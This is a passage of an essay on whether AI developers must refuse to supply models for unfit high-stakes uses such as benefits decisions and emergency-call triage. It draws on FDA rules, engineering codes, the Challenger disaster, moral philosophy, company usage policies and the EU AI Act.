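Off-label use also has a starting point that general-purpose models lack. Before a surgeon uses a device in an unapproved way, the FDA has usually authorised it for at least one purpose or decided that devices of its kind are safe enough to skip review, and the surgeon can reason from there to a similar use. A general-purpose model has no authorised use. The closest equivalent is the developer's list of intended uses, which the developer can change at any time.

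Developers can often see more of how their products are used than device makers can, which is another reason they should not claim the same protection. Acclarent couldn't see what a surgeon put into the Stratus unless it had someone in the room. A developer that hosts its own model may be able to see that a customer is sending it thousands of emergency calls, subject to the privacy terms they have agreed. The excuse that a company only knew about a use is weaker when the company could have stopped it the same day.

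The benefits of off-label medicine are a good argument against forbidding every untested use of AI. A rural clinic may have no interpreter for a patient who speaks a rare language, and the developer may never find it worthwhile to test its model for that clinic. A nurse who uses the model to ask simple questions, and calls a doctor if the answers don't make sense, is probably helping the patient. The developer has a much stronger case for refusing a customer who wants to replace the nurse with the model.

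### Whether existing device rules are enough

The FDA had received hundreds of comments on its discussion paper by early November 2026, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). Business groups mostly worry that the agency will regulate too much. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two-part risk assessment but wants the FDA to leave out software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device. It warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. Lenz thinks the FDA's ideas for design and review before sale appear to fit its existing processes, though some of the monitoring after sale may need new legal powers.

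The Petrie-Flom article also argues that existing law is broad enough, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that health chatbots are already devices and the FDA is failing to do its job.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for how safely these devices perform, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. These groups have an obvious interest in shifting the blame, but they are right that makers are better able to test the devices. When a doctor notices one strange recommendation, the maker can run 3,000 cases to find out whether it is part of a pattern. The argument for holding makers responsible is weaker if a hospital ignores the maker's instructions or cuts the staff who were meant to check the output.

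Other critics doubt that the FDA is the right regulator for software that does a doctor's work. States license doctors, and the FDA has traditionally stayed out of medical practice. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over such devices and expect confusion between regulators. If a model takes a patient's history, makes a diagnosis and prescribes a drug, it may legally count as a device, but it is unclear who would take disciplinary action over malpractice.

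Existing rules seem adequate for a product with a specific medical purpose, such as ranking emergency calls, if the FDA enforces them. They work badly for a general chatbot whose developer disclaims medical use. If the FDA accepts the disclaimer, nobody has to show that the chatbot's medical answers are safe, however many people rely on them. If it rejects the disclaimer, it may have to review a product whose possible medical uses nobody can list. It could instead require developers to test only the medical uses they can see are common, such as asking whether chest pain needs an ambulance. The FDA would then have to look at actual use more than it does now, and might need a new statute to do so.

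None of this helps the disability claimants, because deciding who gets benefits is not diagnosis or treatment in the ordinary sense, even though the model reads medical records. No agency like the FDA has to authorise a model before a benefits office uses it.

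## Whether there is a moral duty beyond the law

The developer in the disability example could lawfully sell the agency the model after disclosing the nine wrongful denials in 3,000 cases, as long as the contract reflected the disclosure. The claimants would have no say in the deal and probably no legal claim against the developer if the model harmed them. Some people would say the developer must still refuse. Others think honest disclosure is enough, or that decisions about public services belong to public bodies, not companies.

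### Consent, disclosure and public authority

The case for refusing starts with the people who bear the harm. A county can accept a risk to its own budget, but the man whose wife has collapsed never agreed to any risk. If the developer knows that its model will rank some strokes too low and that nobody will catch the errors, it shares responsibility for the harm, because it chose to supply the model and take the money anyway. An honest letter to the county doesn't remove that responsibility, just as a school's signed waiver doesn't excuse a garage that rents it a bus with failing brakes.

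A supplier participates in a wrong when it knows that its product is worse than what people could reasonably expect in its place, such as a competent dispatcher. Knowing that the product will sometimes fail is not enough, because every developer knows this about its model, just as everyone who builds a road knows that people will die on it.

Defenders of disclosure reply that public bodies routinely accept risks on other people's behalf, as when a county sets speed limits, decides how many ambulances to buy or closes fire stations. Once a county has the developer's test results, it usually knows more about the decision than the developer does, because it also knows its own call centre. Frequent refusals would also give customers a reason to be vague. A county that expects to lose the contract if it describes its plans honestly will ask for "workflow support", and the developer will lose its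 chance to warn anyone.

The argument from public authority applies even when the developer knows the call centre as well as the county does. How many missed strokes a county should tolerate to save $300,000 is not a technical question. Voters can remove the county's leaders and courts can review their decisions, but nobody elected the developer. If three or four companies supply most of the capable models, and each refuses to supply them for policies it considers unwise, the companies have something close to a veto over public services. Anthropic accepted part of this argument in its dispute with the Pentagon. It agreed that military decisions belong to the government, but said it would not "knowingly provide" a product that endangered soldiers and civilians.

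If a company declines a contract, the county can still hire dispatchers or buy from someone else. The worry about a veto is therefore strongest when the developer has no real competitor. The argument also assumes that the public body is accountable to the people at risk, but some of the county's Spanish speakers may not be able to vote.

### What professional codes require

Professional codes are good evidence of what practitioners think they owe to people other than their clients. The National Society of Professional Engineers requires its members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" and to work only in areas where they are competent. They must tell a client if they believe a project won't succeed. If someone overrules their judgment and this endangers life or property, they must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority.

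NSPE's strictest rule forbids engineers to complete, sign or seal plans that don't meet engineering standards. If the client insists, the engineer must notify the authorities and withdraw. This is very close to a duty to refuse, since the client's informed consent makes no difference. But the rule can be applied only where standards exist, as they do for bridges, and hardly any exist for particular uses of a general-purpose model.

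The Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics (ACM 2018) leaves more to judgment. It requires computing professionals to disclose a system's limitations fully to the appropriate parties and to take "extraordinary care" over risks in machine learning. If a system's future risks can't be reliably predicted, professionals must reassess it frequently "or it should not be deployed". Professionals who lack the expertise for a job must tell the client, who may give them time to learn, hire someone else or drop the project. But the professionals' own ethical judgment is the final guide to whether they take the work. AAAI, the association of AI researchers, has adapted this code for its own members.

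One ACM case study describes a fictional web filter for schools and libraries. The company that makes it lets the filter learn from users' feedback, activists exploit this, and the filter starts blocking pages about vaccination and climate change. ACM concludes that the company has caused harm and must fix the filter, but doesn't suggest that it should have refused to supply the schools.

The best support for relying on disclosure comes from IEEE's *Code of Ethics* (1990), which let electrical and electronics engineers take on technical work if they were qualified "or after full disclosure of pertinent limitations". But that clause is mainly about an engineer's own competence and doesn't cover whether a client can accept a danger to strangers. A later version of the code also puts public safety first. NCEES's *Summary of US Engineering Societies' Codes of Ethics* (2019) has separate columns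 for disclosing concerns to clients and to authorities, which suggests that engineers don't always think telling the client is enough.

These codes bind people, not companies. NSPE answers that "real persons" set company policy, so engineers can't escape their duties by working for a corporation. But many people who build AI models belong to none of these societies, and losing an ACM membership is a mild punishment, so the codes can't do much to enforce a duty to refuse. They do show that many engineers would reject the idea that they have no further duty once a client has signed.

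### The night before the Challenger launch

Morton Thiokol made the solid-fuel boosters for NASA's space shuttle. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of each booster, and a serious leak of hot gas could destroy the shuttle. NASA's coldest shuttle launch until then took place in January 1985, with the O-rings at 53°F, and soot got past some of the seals.

Thiokol then tested how well a rubber O-ring kept contact with the metal as a joint opened, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. At 100°F the O-ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it still hadn't regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. In July one of them, Roger Boisjoly, warned Thiokol's vice president of engineering in a memo that a failed joint could kill people. According to an earlier memo that month, NASA might give the contract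 to a competitor if Thiokol didn't solve the problem in time.

On January 27, 1986, with freezing weather forecast for the next morning, Thiokol's engineers recommended by telephone that NASA not launch below 53°F. George Hardy, an official at Marshall, the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch over the contractor's objection. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague kept objecting. According to Boisjoly, a senior manager then told the head of engineering to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers reversed the advice, and Thiokol faxed NASA a recommendation to launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven crew members.

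The Presidential Commission found that Thiokol changed its position, against its engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". The Online Ethics Center, which publishes Boisjoly's account, attributes the change to fear that NASA would stop using Thiokol as its only booster contractor.

A refusal from Thiokol would probably have stopped the launch. Hardy wouldn't have gone ahead without the company's agreement, and the launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he wouldn't have launched if he had known about the 53-degree advice. The supplier gave in to pressure from NASA officials, who never overrode it.

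Disclosure failed even though Thiokol had told its customer. Officials at Marshall heard the engineers' case that night, but Thomas and three other senior officials testified that they never learned of the objection. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, reports the commission's conclusion that managers at both organisations knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. John Young, chief of the Astronaut Office, called the joint "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about", so it is hard to argue that the crew had accepted the risk.

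The engineers' evidence looks stronger now than it did then. Boisjoly couldn't put a number on the danger, and soot had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F. The head of engineering testified that Thiokol normally had to show its boosters were ready to fly, but that night he felt the company had to prove they would fail, and it couldn't. Boisjoly accepted that managers had the right to decide after hearing an engineer's advice.

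The more harm waiting would do, the more evidence a supplier should need before refusing. NASA could have launched Challenger on a warmer day, so even a modest chance of losing the crew was reason enough to wait. One official did worry that a rule against launching below 53 degrees might delay the launch until April. An emergency service that already misses many strokes may lose patients with every month of delay, so a developer should want better evidence before refusing to help it.

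### If someone else would sell it

A developer tempted by the county's contract may say that if it refuses, a competitor with a worse model will take the contract. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He gives the example of a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons because another scientist would accept it anyway. Glover points out that hired killers and torturers could use the same excuse, since someone will always do those jobs.

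He still takes the excuse seriously, because he thinks an act's consequences determine whether it is right. He doesn't think it helps to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. A full description of the scientist's act includes the fact that someone equally qualified would take the job if the scientist refused, and if everyone in exactly that position accepted, the outcome wouldn't change.

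Glover's better reply is that the excuse that someone else would take the job ignores side effects. A scientist who turns it down can do useful research instead, may make the work less respectable among colleagues, and can criticise it without looking like a hypocrite. Some side effects also reinforce themselves, as when people sell a currency because they see others selling it. Glover calls these spirals.

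The excuse that a competitor would make the sale anyway also depends on how likely that is. Suppose a county's dispatchers give too low a priority to 4 of 80 Spanish-language stroke calls, the developer's model would do so for 10, and a rival's model would do so for 16. If the county is certain to buy one of the models, the developer prevents six errors by selling. But if the developer refuses, the county might keep its dispatchers instead of buying the rival's model. If the chance that it buys the rival's model is q, the average number of errors after a refusal is 16q + 4(1 − q), which is less than 10 whenever q is less than one half. The developer can reduce q by explaining its refusal and sharing its test results.

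The excuse that someone else would sell the model anyway can also spiral. Four developers could each sell a county an unfit model because any of the other three would. Each would be right about the others, but only because all four had accepted the excuse. If one developer refuses, the excuse becomes less true for the next. Thiokol couldn't have used it the night before the Challenger launch, because no competitor could have supplied a booster by morning.

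A related excuse is that the harm to each person is too small to matter. Glover imagines 100 bandits who each take one bean from every villager's plate instead of a whole lunch from one villager. No villager notices any single theft, but they all go hungry. Similarly, a model that underpaid 40,000 disabled claimants by $1 a month would cost them $480,000 a year in total.

The philosopher Bernard Williams objected to judging acts only by their total results. In his example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives but offer to free nineteen if a visitor shoots one. Williams thought it wasn't obvious that the visitor should accept, because what people do themselves matters to their integrity. Glover replies that other people suffer so that the visitor can keep a clear conscience, and that someone can show an admirable character while making the wrong choice. Glover seems right about companies,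 whose self-respect matters less than six missed strokes. An engineer who can't bear to work on the product has a better claim to step aside, especially if a colleague can take over.

Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on Glover's essay, objects that unfairness can be bad even when it burdens nobody. Glover thinks it is unfair to stop helping people push a car, because they then have to push harder, but not to skip voting, because that makes nobody else's task harder. A developer that wins a contract only because its competitors had scruples is profiting from their restraint, even if callers end up no worse off.

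### When refusing costs lives

Refusing can do harm even if no other developer supplies a model instead. If the developer refuses the disability agency, the agency keeps its examiners, who wrongly deny about 1,700 more people a year than the model would. None of those people will sue the developer, so a company that listens mainly to its lawyers will probably give them too little weight.

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend judging the release of a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. The same kind of comparison also works for judging whether a model is fit for a particular use.

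It also weakens the objection that claimants haven't consented to the model, because they never consented to the examiners' mistakes either. If the model lowers the risk for every group of claimants, they would all have good reason to accept it in advance.

A model that makes fewer errors than examiners on average can still make more errors for a particular group. Suppose 400 claimants a year have a certain rare disease, and the examiners wrongly deny 8 of them while the model would wrongly deny 200. Those 400 people have reason to object, however much everyone else gains. The agency could have examiners decide their claims and use the model for the rest. The developer should therefore compare the model with the best arrangement the agency could realistically manage, not just with its present one.

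### What the developer can't see, and what it might be hiding

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument, that safety depends on context, is a good reason not to refuse whole categories of use. A ban on "benefits decisions" would stop an agency from using the model to approve clear cases, even though that use could help many claimants and harm hardly any.

Ignorance is a poor excuse when the customer has already explained the use, or would if asked. If the customer won't answer, the developer can't tell whether the model is fit. That hardly matters for a tool that summarises meetings, but before selling one that ranks emergency calls, the developer should find out who will catch its errors.

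Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that developers morally ought to bear some of the costs of harmful uses, because they profit from the beneficial ones. A developer could, for example, pay into a fund for people wrongly denied help because of its model. Compensation would do a lot for someone who had lost six months of benefits but much less for the family of someone who died waiting for an ambulance, so such a fund helps to justify only some sales.

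Companies can also have selfish reasons to refuse. A refusal may bring good publicity, avoid a lawsuit or get rid of an unprofitable customer. Engineers have defended a self-serving rule on safety grounds before. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) used to forbid its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978, and NSPE's code now notes that engineers and firms may refuse to bid, but only individually. A developer likewise takes less legal risk if it decides on its own to turn a customer down than if it agrees with competitors to do so.

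A selfish motive doesn't make a refusal wrong. If the model would miss strokes, callers benefit from the refusal even if the developer only wanted good headlines. But outsiders have less reason to trust a safety claim they can't check when the claim also benefits the company making it. The developer can help by publishing its test results, stating what results would change its decision, and applying the same standard to its favourite customers.

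### When the three answers agree

People who disagree about consent, disclosure and public authority should still agree about many sales. They could all support a sale if the responsible officials have the test results in writing, decide openly and answer to the public for the decision. The model would also have to leave every affected group at least as safe as the best alternative the customer could realistically provide. The disability agency could meet these conditions by publicly raising its error limit and leaving the rare-disease claims to examiners.

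They should all oppose a sale if good evidence shows that the model is worse than what it would replace and the people with authority to decide haven't seen that evidence. Suppose a county manager asks the developer to leave the stroke results out of the file for the elected council. The callers haven't consented, the council doesn't have the facts, and nobody accountable has decided to take the risk. The Challenger launch was a similar case, although the engineers' evidence was less certain.

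### Where they still disagree

Suppose instead that the council reads the results, debates them in public, and lawfully votes to buy the model and spend the savings on an ambulance for another part of the county. The model ranks 10 Spanish-language stroke calls too low, compared with 4 for the dispatchers. Defenders of disclosure and of public authority would probably let the sale go ahead. Someone who insists on consent would not, because Spanish speakers would face a greater risk of having a stroke call ranked too low so that other people could have an ambulance. ACM's code supports that objection, since it gives priority to less advantaged people when groups' interests conflict. The objection is strong if those residents had no real voice in the vote, and weaker if their own representatives backed the plan.

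If a private ambulance company, which doesn't answer to voters, buys the same model after reading the same results, a defender of disclosure would still allow the sale. The argument from public authority is inconclusive unless a regulator has approved the use. The argument from consent supports refusing, and it seems right here, because signing a contract doesn't entitle two companies to accept a risk to strangers' lives.

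Secret uses are harder to judge. A defence ministry may say that well-informed officials have approved a use it can't describe. The developer can disclose the model's general weaknesses, but it can't check whether they matter for this use or who would be harmed. How far the developer should trust the ministry depends on how well courts and legislators can oversee secret work.

The disagreement remains even if a competitor with a worse model is certain to make the sale should the developer refuse. With the figures above, the developer would prevent six errors a year by selling the county a model that it knows is worse than the dispatchers. Someone who cares only about results would tell it to sell, while someone who thinks that knowledge makes a supplier a participant might still tell it to refuse. The person who favors refusal would then have to justify it to the six additional patients affected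 by errors each year.

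## Ways of declining, and companies that have done so

A developer that thinks its model is unfit for the county's call centre can require a person to check the rankings, limit the model to some calls, or forbid this use while selling the model for others. Narrower limits preserve more of the benefit but depend more on the customer's honesty, because the developer rarely sees what happens in a call centre.

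### Requiring a human reviewer

The mildest restriction lets the model recommend a decision but requires a person to make it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since November 12, 2026, requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" any recommendation in eleven high-risk areas before a customer acts on it. The reviewer needs training or experience in the field and the authority to change the result. The customer must also tell the person affected that it used AI.

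Public benefits and medical triage are both on the list, so the disability agency couldn't send denial letters from the model without review. It could still approve claims automatically, because the policy waives review for decisions wholly in the claimant's favour, but a reduced benefit would still need review.

Rereading all 60,000 or so denials a year would cost $3.6 million of the $6 million the agency hoped to save. If reviewers caught four in five of the model's 300 wrongful denials, the remaining 60 would be within the agency's limit.

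The requirement fails if reviewers approve every denial. With 5,000 denials a month, ten reviewers working 240 days a year would each get 25 a day, or about 19 minutes per file. Two reviewers would have less than four minutes per file. The developer can't tell from its servers whether reviewers are careful, but it could ask the agency for a monthly count of reversals. About 25 of the 5,000 denials would be wrong, and careful reviewers should reverse about 20 of those. If reviewers reverse none, they almost certainly aren't reading the files. A developer could make continued access depend on this count, though its general usage policy is unlikely to go into such detail.

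### Limiting the volume, the setting or the customer

A cap on volume limits the harm even if the reviewers do nothing. If the agency may use the model for only 10,000 claims in the first year, an error rate of 0.3% means 30 wrongful denials instead of 300, and the agency keeps enough examiners to take the work back. The agency also loses most of the savings and has to run two systems at once. The developer can enforce the cap by counting requests, without reading anyone's medical records. But the agency could get around it by opening a second account through a cloud company, and a few good months on easy claims might persuade both sides to lift the cap too early.

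Limits on where a model is used are harder to enforce, because a request from a live call centre can look just like one from a training exercise. Google sets such limits for unfinished products. Its *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* restrict customers to evaluation and testing unless Google agrees otherwise in writing. Its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) forbid customers to use its robot-controlling models for safety-critical work, such as in health care or transport. Google explains, more plainly than developers usually do, that these models are unfit for such work because it hasn't tested them with every make of robot and they may behave unpredictably.

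A developer can also reserve a use for customers it has checked. Anthropic runs verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, through which customers can apply for less restrictive safeguards. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from November 20, require its approval for national security, intelligence and police uses, and any exception to its rules covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. This vetting mainly helps prevent misuse. To judge whether a model is fit for a use, the developer would also have to ask what tests the customer has run and, for a dispatch service, how many dispatchers work at night.

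Vetting takes time, and small customers may give up. OpenAI used to vet customers much more widely. According to its changelog, it reviewed applications until October 2022, when it stopped making the people who built them wait for approval. Two weeks later it dropped the requirement to register applications and relied on monitoring instead. A company with hundreds of millions of users can't interview them all, but it could still review the much smaller number that want to use its models to decide benefit claims or rank emergency calls.

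A developer with a good vetting process can still miss the customer who ends up using its model. OpenAI requires approval for platforms that give others direct access to its models, but not for firms that only build a model into an application. The firm that makes the call-ranking product would therefore not need approval. OpenAI's other rules would still apply to the firm, but OpenAI might never learn that the county was using the product.

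### Forbidding the use in the contract

Developers most commonly decline a use through their usage policies. Klyman (2024) explains in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* that these policies bind customers because developers write them into their terms of service or copyright licences. A list of "out-of-scope uses" in a model's documentation usually isn't binding. Klyman found 127 different restrictions in the policies of 30 developers. Only eight policies explicitly restricted medical advice, while 26 prohibited disinformation.

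The largest developers of closed models now have similar rules on high-stakes decisions. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans automated decisions that materially harm individual rights in high-risk domains, unless a person supervises them. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers an open-weight model, instead bans activities that risk death or bodily harm. Meta's earlier *Use Policy* for Llama 3 had nearly the same list of banned activities.

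| Developer | Examples of forbidden uses | Uses that need a human reviewer | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Deciding or suggesting whom to investigate, arrest or sentence | Recommendations in 11 areas, including medicine, credit, jobs and public benefits | Effects on health, rights and livelihoods; a qualified person should stay accountable |
| OpenAI | Predicting crime solely from someone's traits or profile | High-stakes actions in areas such as medicine, housing and essential government services | People should be able to make decisions about their own lives |
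| Google | Clinical practice and medical advice through the Gemini API | Harmful decisions in areas such as employment, health care and social welfare | None for most rules; incomplete testing for robots |
| Meta | Operating critical infrastructure, transport technology or heavy machinery | No general requirement | Risk of death or bodily harm |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would all forbid the disability agency's original plan, in which nobody reads the file before a denial. Meta's ban on operating critical infrastructure probably wouldn't cover a benefits office, and it might or might not cover an emergency call centre.

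Companies seldom give unfitness as their reason for declining a use. Google's restriction on robots would lose its purpose if the models stopped making errors, but Anthropic could still want a person to answer for each denial. OpenAI also emphasises human judgment and accountability for decisions such as the use of force in its principles for national security work. Anthropic says in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) that the new version draws on patterns of misuse in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance.

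The rules on reviewers also don't depend on measured performance. They require a reviewer, and allow the use once there is one, whether the model wrongly denies one claim in a million or one in twenty. That is understandable in a policy for millions of customers. But if a developer's own tests show that the model fails at a particular customer's task, the developer can't treat compliance with its general policy as proof that the model is fit for that task.

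Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reports that Anthropic can now act if it suspects a violation, whereas under the old policy it could act if it learned of one. Anthropic's possible responses range from a warning to ending access. Acting on suspicion could protect claimants sooner, but it will disrupt some customers who have done nothing wrong. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* page describes a slower process, in which automated systems and human reviewers look for misuse, Google notifies confirmed violators, and repeated violations may lead to restrictions.

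An unreviewed benefits decision is hard to detect. A request to summarise a medical file and compare it with a list of criteria looks the same whether an examiner reads the answer or a script turns it into a denial letter. Anthropic's policy exempts summaries that aren't the final recommendation, so its monitors would have to look for patterns, such as hundreds of files processed overnight and a letter drafted after each one. Google logs paying customers' prompts for a limited time to detect violations. This helps, but it means holding sensitive records. Klyman also warns that strict enforcement can obstruct researchers and beneficial uses.

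Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reported that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. Google and OpenAI now describe a way to appeal. None of the three closed developers' policies includes a count of customers who lost access for letting a model make high-stakes decisions alone.

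### Why released weights leave only the contract

A developer of an open-weight model publishes the file of numbers that makes the model work. The county can download it and run it on its own computers without an internet connection. The developer then receives no requests, so it can't notice that the county is ranking emergency calls or switch the model off. The county can also retrain the model to remove refusals that the developer built in.

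The developer is left with the licence. It can declare that a customer has broken the licence and sue, but it first has to find out and then prove what happened on someone else's machines. A lawsuit is also an awkward remedy if a software firm has passed the model to a county that never accepted the licence. Google, for example, releases open-weight health models for others to build on. Its *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* forbids automated decisions that affect people's rights or well-being, but Google can't watch a clinic that runs one of those models on its own server.

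Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for intelligence work. Meta replied that its policy prohibited this, but the researchers already had the weights. That was misuse, and a determined violator may ignore any licence, though an organisation with a legal department, such as an ambulance service, is more likely to comply. A developer that expects serious unfit uses should decide about them before release, because it can't withdraw the weights afterwards.

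### Turning the customer down

Declining the whole contract is the easiest restriction to enforce, because the developer only has to refuse to sign. But the customer loses the harmless uses along with the dangerous one, and the refusal fails if the customer buys something worse elsewhere. Two American companies declined face recognition contracts in 2019, and both gave accuracy as a reason.

In April of that year Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a conference at Stanford that the company had turned down a California police agency, which he didn't name. According to Reuters, the agency wanted face recognition in officers' cars and body cameras to check everyone they pulled over against a database of suspects. Microsoft concluded that officers would wrongly hold more women and minorities for questioning, because the technology had been trained mostly on pictures of white men.

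Smith didn't give an error rate for the proposed use. The best-known public evidence was Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), which reported that Microsoft's software misjudged the gender of 20.8% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. Guessing gender is a different task from matching a face to a database, so this was more a reason for concern than a measure of the errors police would see.

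Scanning every driver would have been risky even with a fairly accurate system. Suppose one driver in 10,000 is in the database, and the software wrongly matches one innocent driver in 1,000. In 100,000 stops, it would flag about 100 innocent drivers and at most 10 suspects. If most of the wrongly matched drivers were Black women, the average error rate would also greatly understate the risk to them.

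Microsoft did agree to supply face recognition to an American prison, Smith said, because the setting was limited and the company thought it would make the prison safer. Microsoft was therefore refusing a particular use of face recognition rather than the technology itself. In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, it went further and said it would not sell face recognition to US police departments until there was a national law grounded in human rights. A more accurate product could have resolved its 2019 objection but would not have met this condition.

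Axon, the largest American maker of police body cameras, asked a board of outside experts about face recognition before selling it. The board reported in June 2019 that the technology wasn't reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras, and pointed to its unequal performance across races and genders. Body cameras make the task harder because they move with the officer and often film in poor light. Axon accepted the recommendation and said it would not sell face matching for its cameras at that time, but it kept researching the technology.

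Nine members of the board resigned in 2022 over a different product, a drone carrying a Taser. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that about 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada, had begun testing Axon cameras that checked faces against a watch list of about 7,000 people. Axon called this research, not a product launch, but the board's former chair, Barry Friedman, worried that it was going ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert scrutiny.

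Axon could change its mind without betraying its 2019 position. A refusal based on unfitness ought to end when the product becomes fit, and face recognition had improved a great deal in six years. But Axon hadn't said in 2019 how accurate the technology would need to be. If it had named a maximum error rate for each racial group, measured on real body-camera footage, outsiders could have checked whether the cameras in Edmonton met that standard.

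### Withdrawing a model already in use

Withdrawal is the most disruptive option. A developer that hosts the model can end access within minutes, but the disability agency might need three months to bring back the examiners it reassigned. If the developer gives three months' notice, the model will wrongly deny about 75 more people. If the developer ends access immediately, 25,000 claims will go undecided during those three months, and some of those claimants may lose their homes while they wait.

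The decision is different for the call centre if its dispatchers still work there. They make fewer errors than the model on Spanish-language stroke calls, so the county can return those calls to them the same day.

In June 2022, Microsoft stopped offering new customers the features of its face software that inferred emotions, gender, age and other attributes, and gave existing customers until June 30, 2023 to stop using them. For the emotion feature, it cited the lack of scientific agreement about what emotions are, and doubts that the inferences were reliable across regions and groups of people. A year's notice was probably reasonable for software that guessed customers' moods, but would have been much too long for software that missed strokes. A developer and a customer with a high-stakes use should agree on a notice period and a fallback before the model goes live, when neither side is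 in a hurry.

### What a ban changes under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on the provider of a high-risk system. The provider must manage risks, test accuracy, design the system so that people can oversee it, prepare technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system complies with the law. The Act's high-risk uses include deciding eligibility for public benefits and prioritizing emergency calls.

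Under Article 25 of the Act, a customer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk. If a European benefits office buys a chatbot for drafting letters and starts using it to decide claims, the office takes on the provider's duties. A software firm that builds a call-ranking product around a bare model is a provider even without Article 25, because it has made the high-risk system itself.

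When a customer changes the purpose, the original company normally stops being the provider of that system. It must still give the new provider the necessary information, reasonable technical access and other help, especially for the conformity assessment. But it has no such duty if it has "clearly specified" that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

(Read literally, this exception cancels the whole paragraph, including the sentence under which the original company stops being the provider. Since the exception goes on to mention the handover of documentation, legislators probably meant only to remove the duty to help.)

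A developer that rules out high-risk uses leaves a customer who ignores the ban with all the duties and no right to the developer's help. That makes the ban more effective, because the benefits office will struggle to complete a conformity assessment without knowing how the developer tested the system. It also gives a developer a reason to forbid high-risk uses even if it is happy to profit from them. A policy that permits benefits decisions with a human reviewer probably doesn't count as ruling them out. A ban that the developer's own sales staff contradict probably doesn't count either, because the Act defines a system's purpose partly by its sales material.

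Despite the exception, the Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to tell companies that build on them about the models' capabilities, limitations and acceptable use policies.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for listed uses, such as benefits and emergency calls, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as many medical devices, from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

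### Whether a ban on paper means anything

A cynic would say that developers write bans to shift blame. If a benefits office breaks the developer's policy and someone loses their home, the developer can point to the policy and still keep its fees. The cynic could add that the fees are largest when the office processes every claim automatically, which the policy forbids.

Google's health care business shows why customers may not take bans seriously. The Gemini API terms prohibit any use in clinical practice. On November 10, 2026, Google Cloud's chief executive announced a "purpose-built" product for the health care industry in *Introducing Gemini for healthcare* (Kurian, 2026). The two products can have different contracts, tests and safeguards, so the announcement doesn't contradict the ban. But a hospital manager who hears about both might conclude that the ban is a formality. Google could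 correct that impression by publishing the tests that its health care product has passed and the ordinary API hasn't.

A written ban can do more than cynics expect. Most large institutions try to follow their contracts, and a worried official in a benefits office can show the clause to a superior. The ban also gives the developer the right to cut off access without first proving in court that the model is dangerous. It is weakest when the developer knows that the customer intends to break it. If a county's request for bids describes rankings that go straight into the ambulance queue, a clause requiring human review is hardly a refusal, because both sides know the county won't obey it.

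A developer could show that it is serious about the ban in several ways, any of which would be more convincing than a longer list of forbidden uses. It could ask high-stakes customers to describe their use and staffing before they sign, include the answers in the contract, and then compare those customers' traffic with their answers. It could stop paying sales staff commission on deals that break the rules. It could also publish how many customers it has turned down or cut off for each kind of use, without naming the customers.

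Turning down money is even better evidence, but only if the sum matters to the company. A single police agency's contract was worth very little to Microsoft. Companies may also exempt large customers from rules they apply to small ones, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all reserve the right to make exceptions. Anthropic can tailor its restrictions for government customers, as it did for Claude Gov, its models for US national security agencies. An exception is easy to defend if the customer has tests or safeguards that others lack, but not if it only has a bigger budget.

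## When the customer insists: Anthropic and the Department of War

A developer can usually end a dispute with a customer by turning down the contract, but Anthropic wanted to keep its customer and decline only two uses. The customer, the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), wanted both restrictions removed. When Anthropic refused, the government barred it from defence work. Anthropic challenged the ban in two federal courts under different statutes, winning in one and losing in the other.

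### The demand for "all lawful uses"

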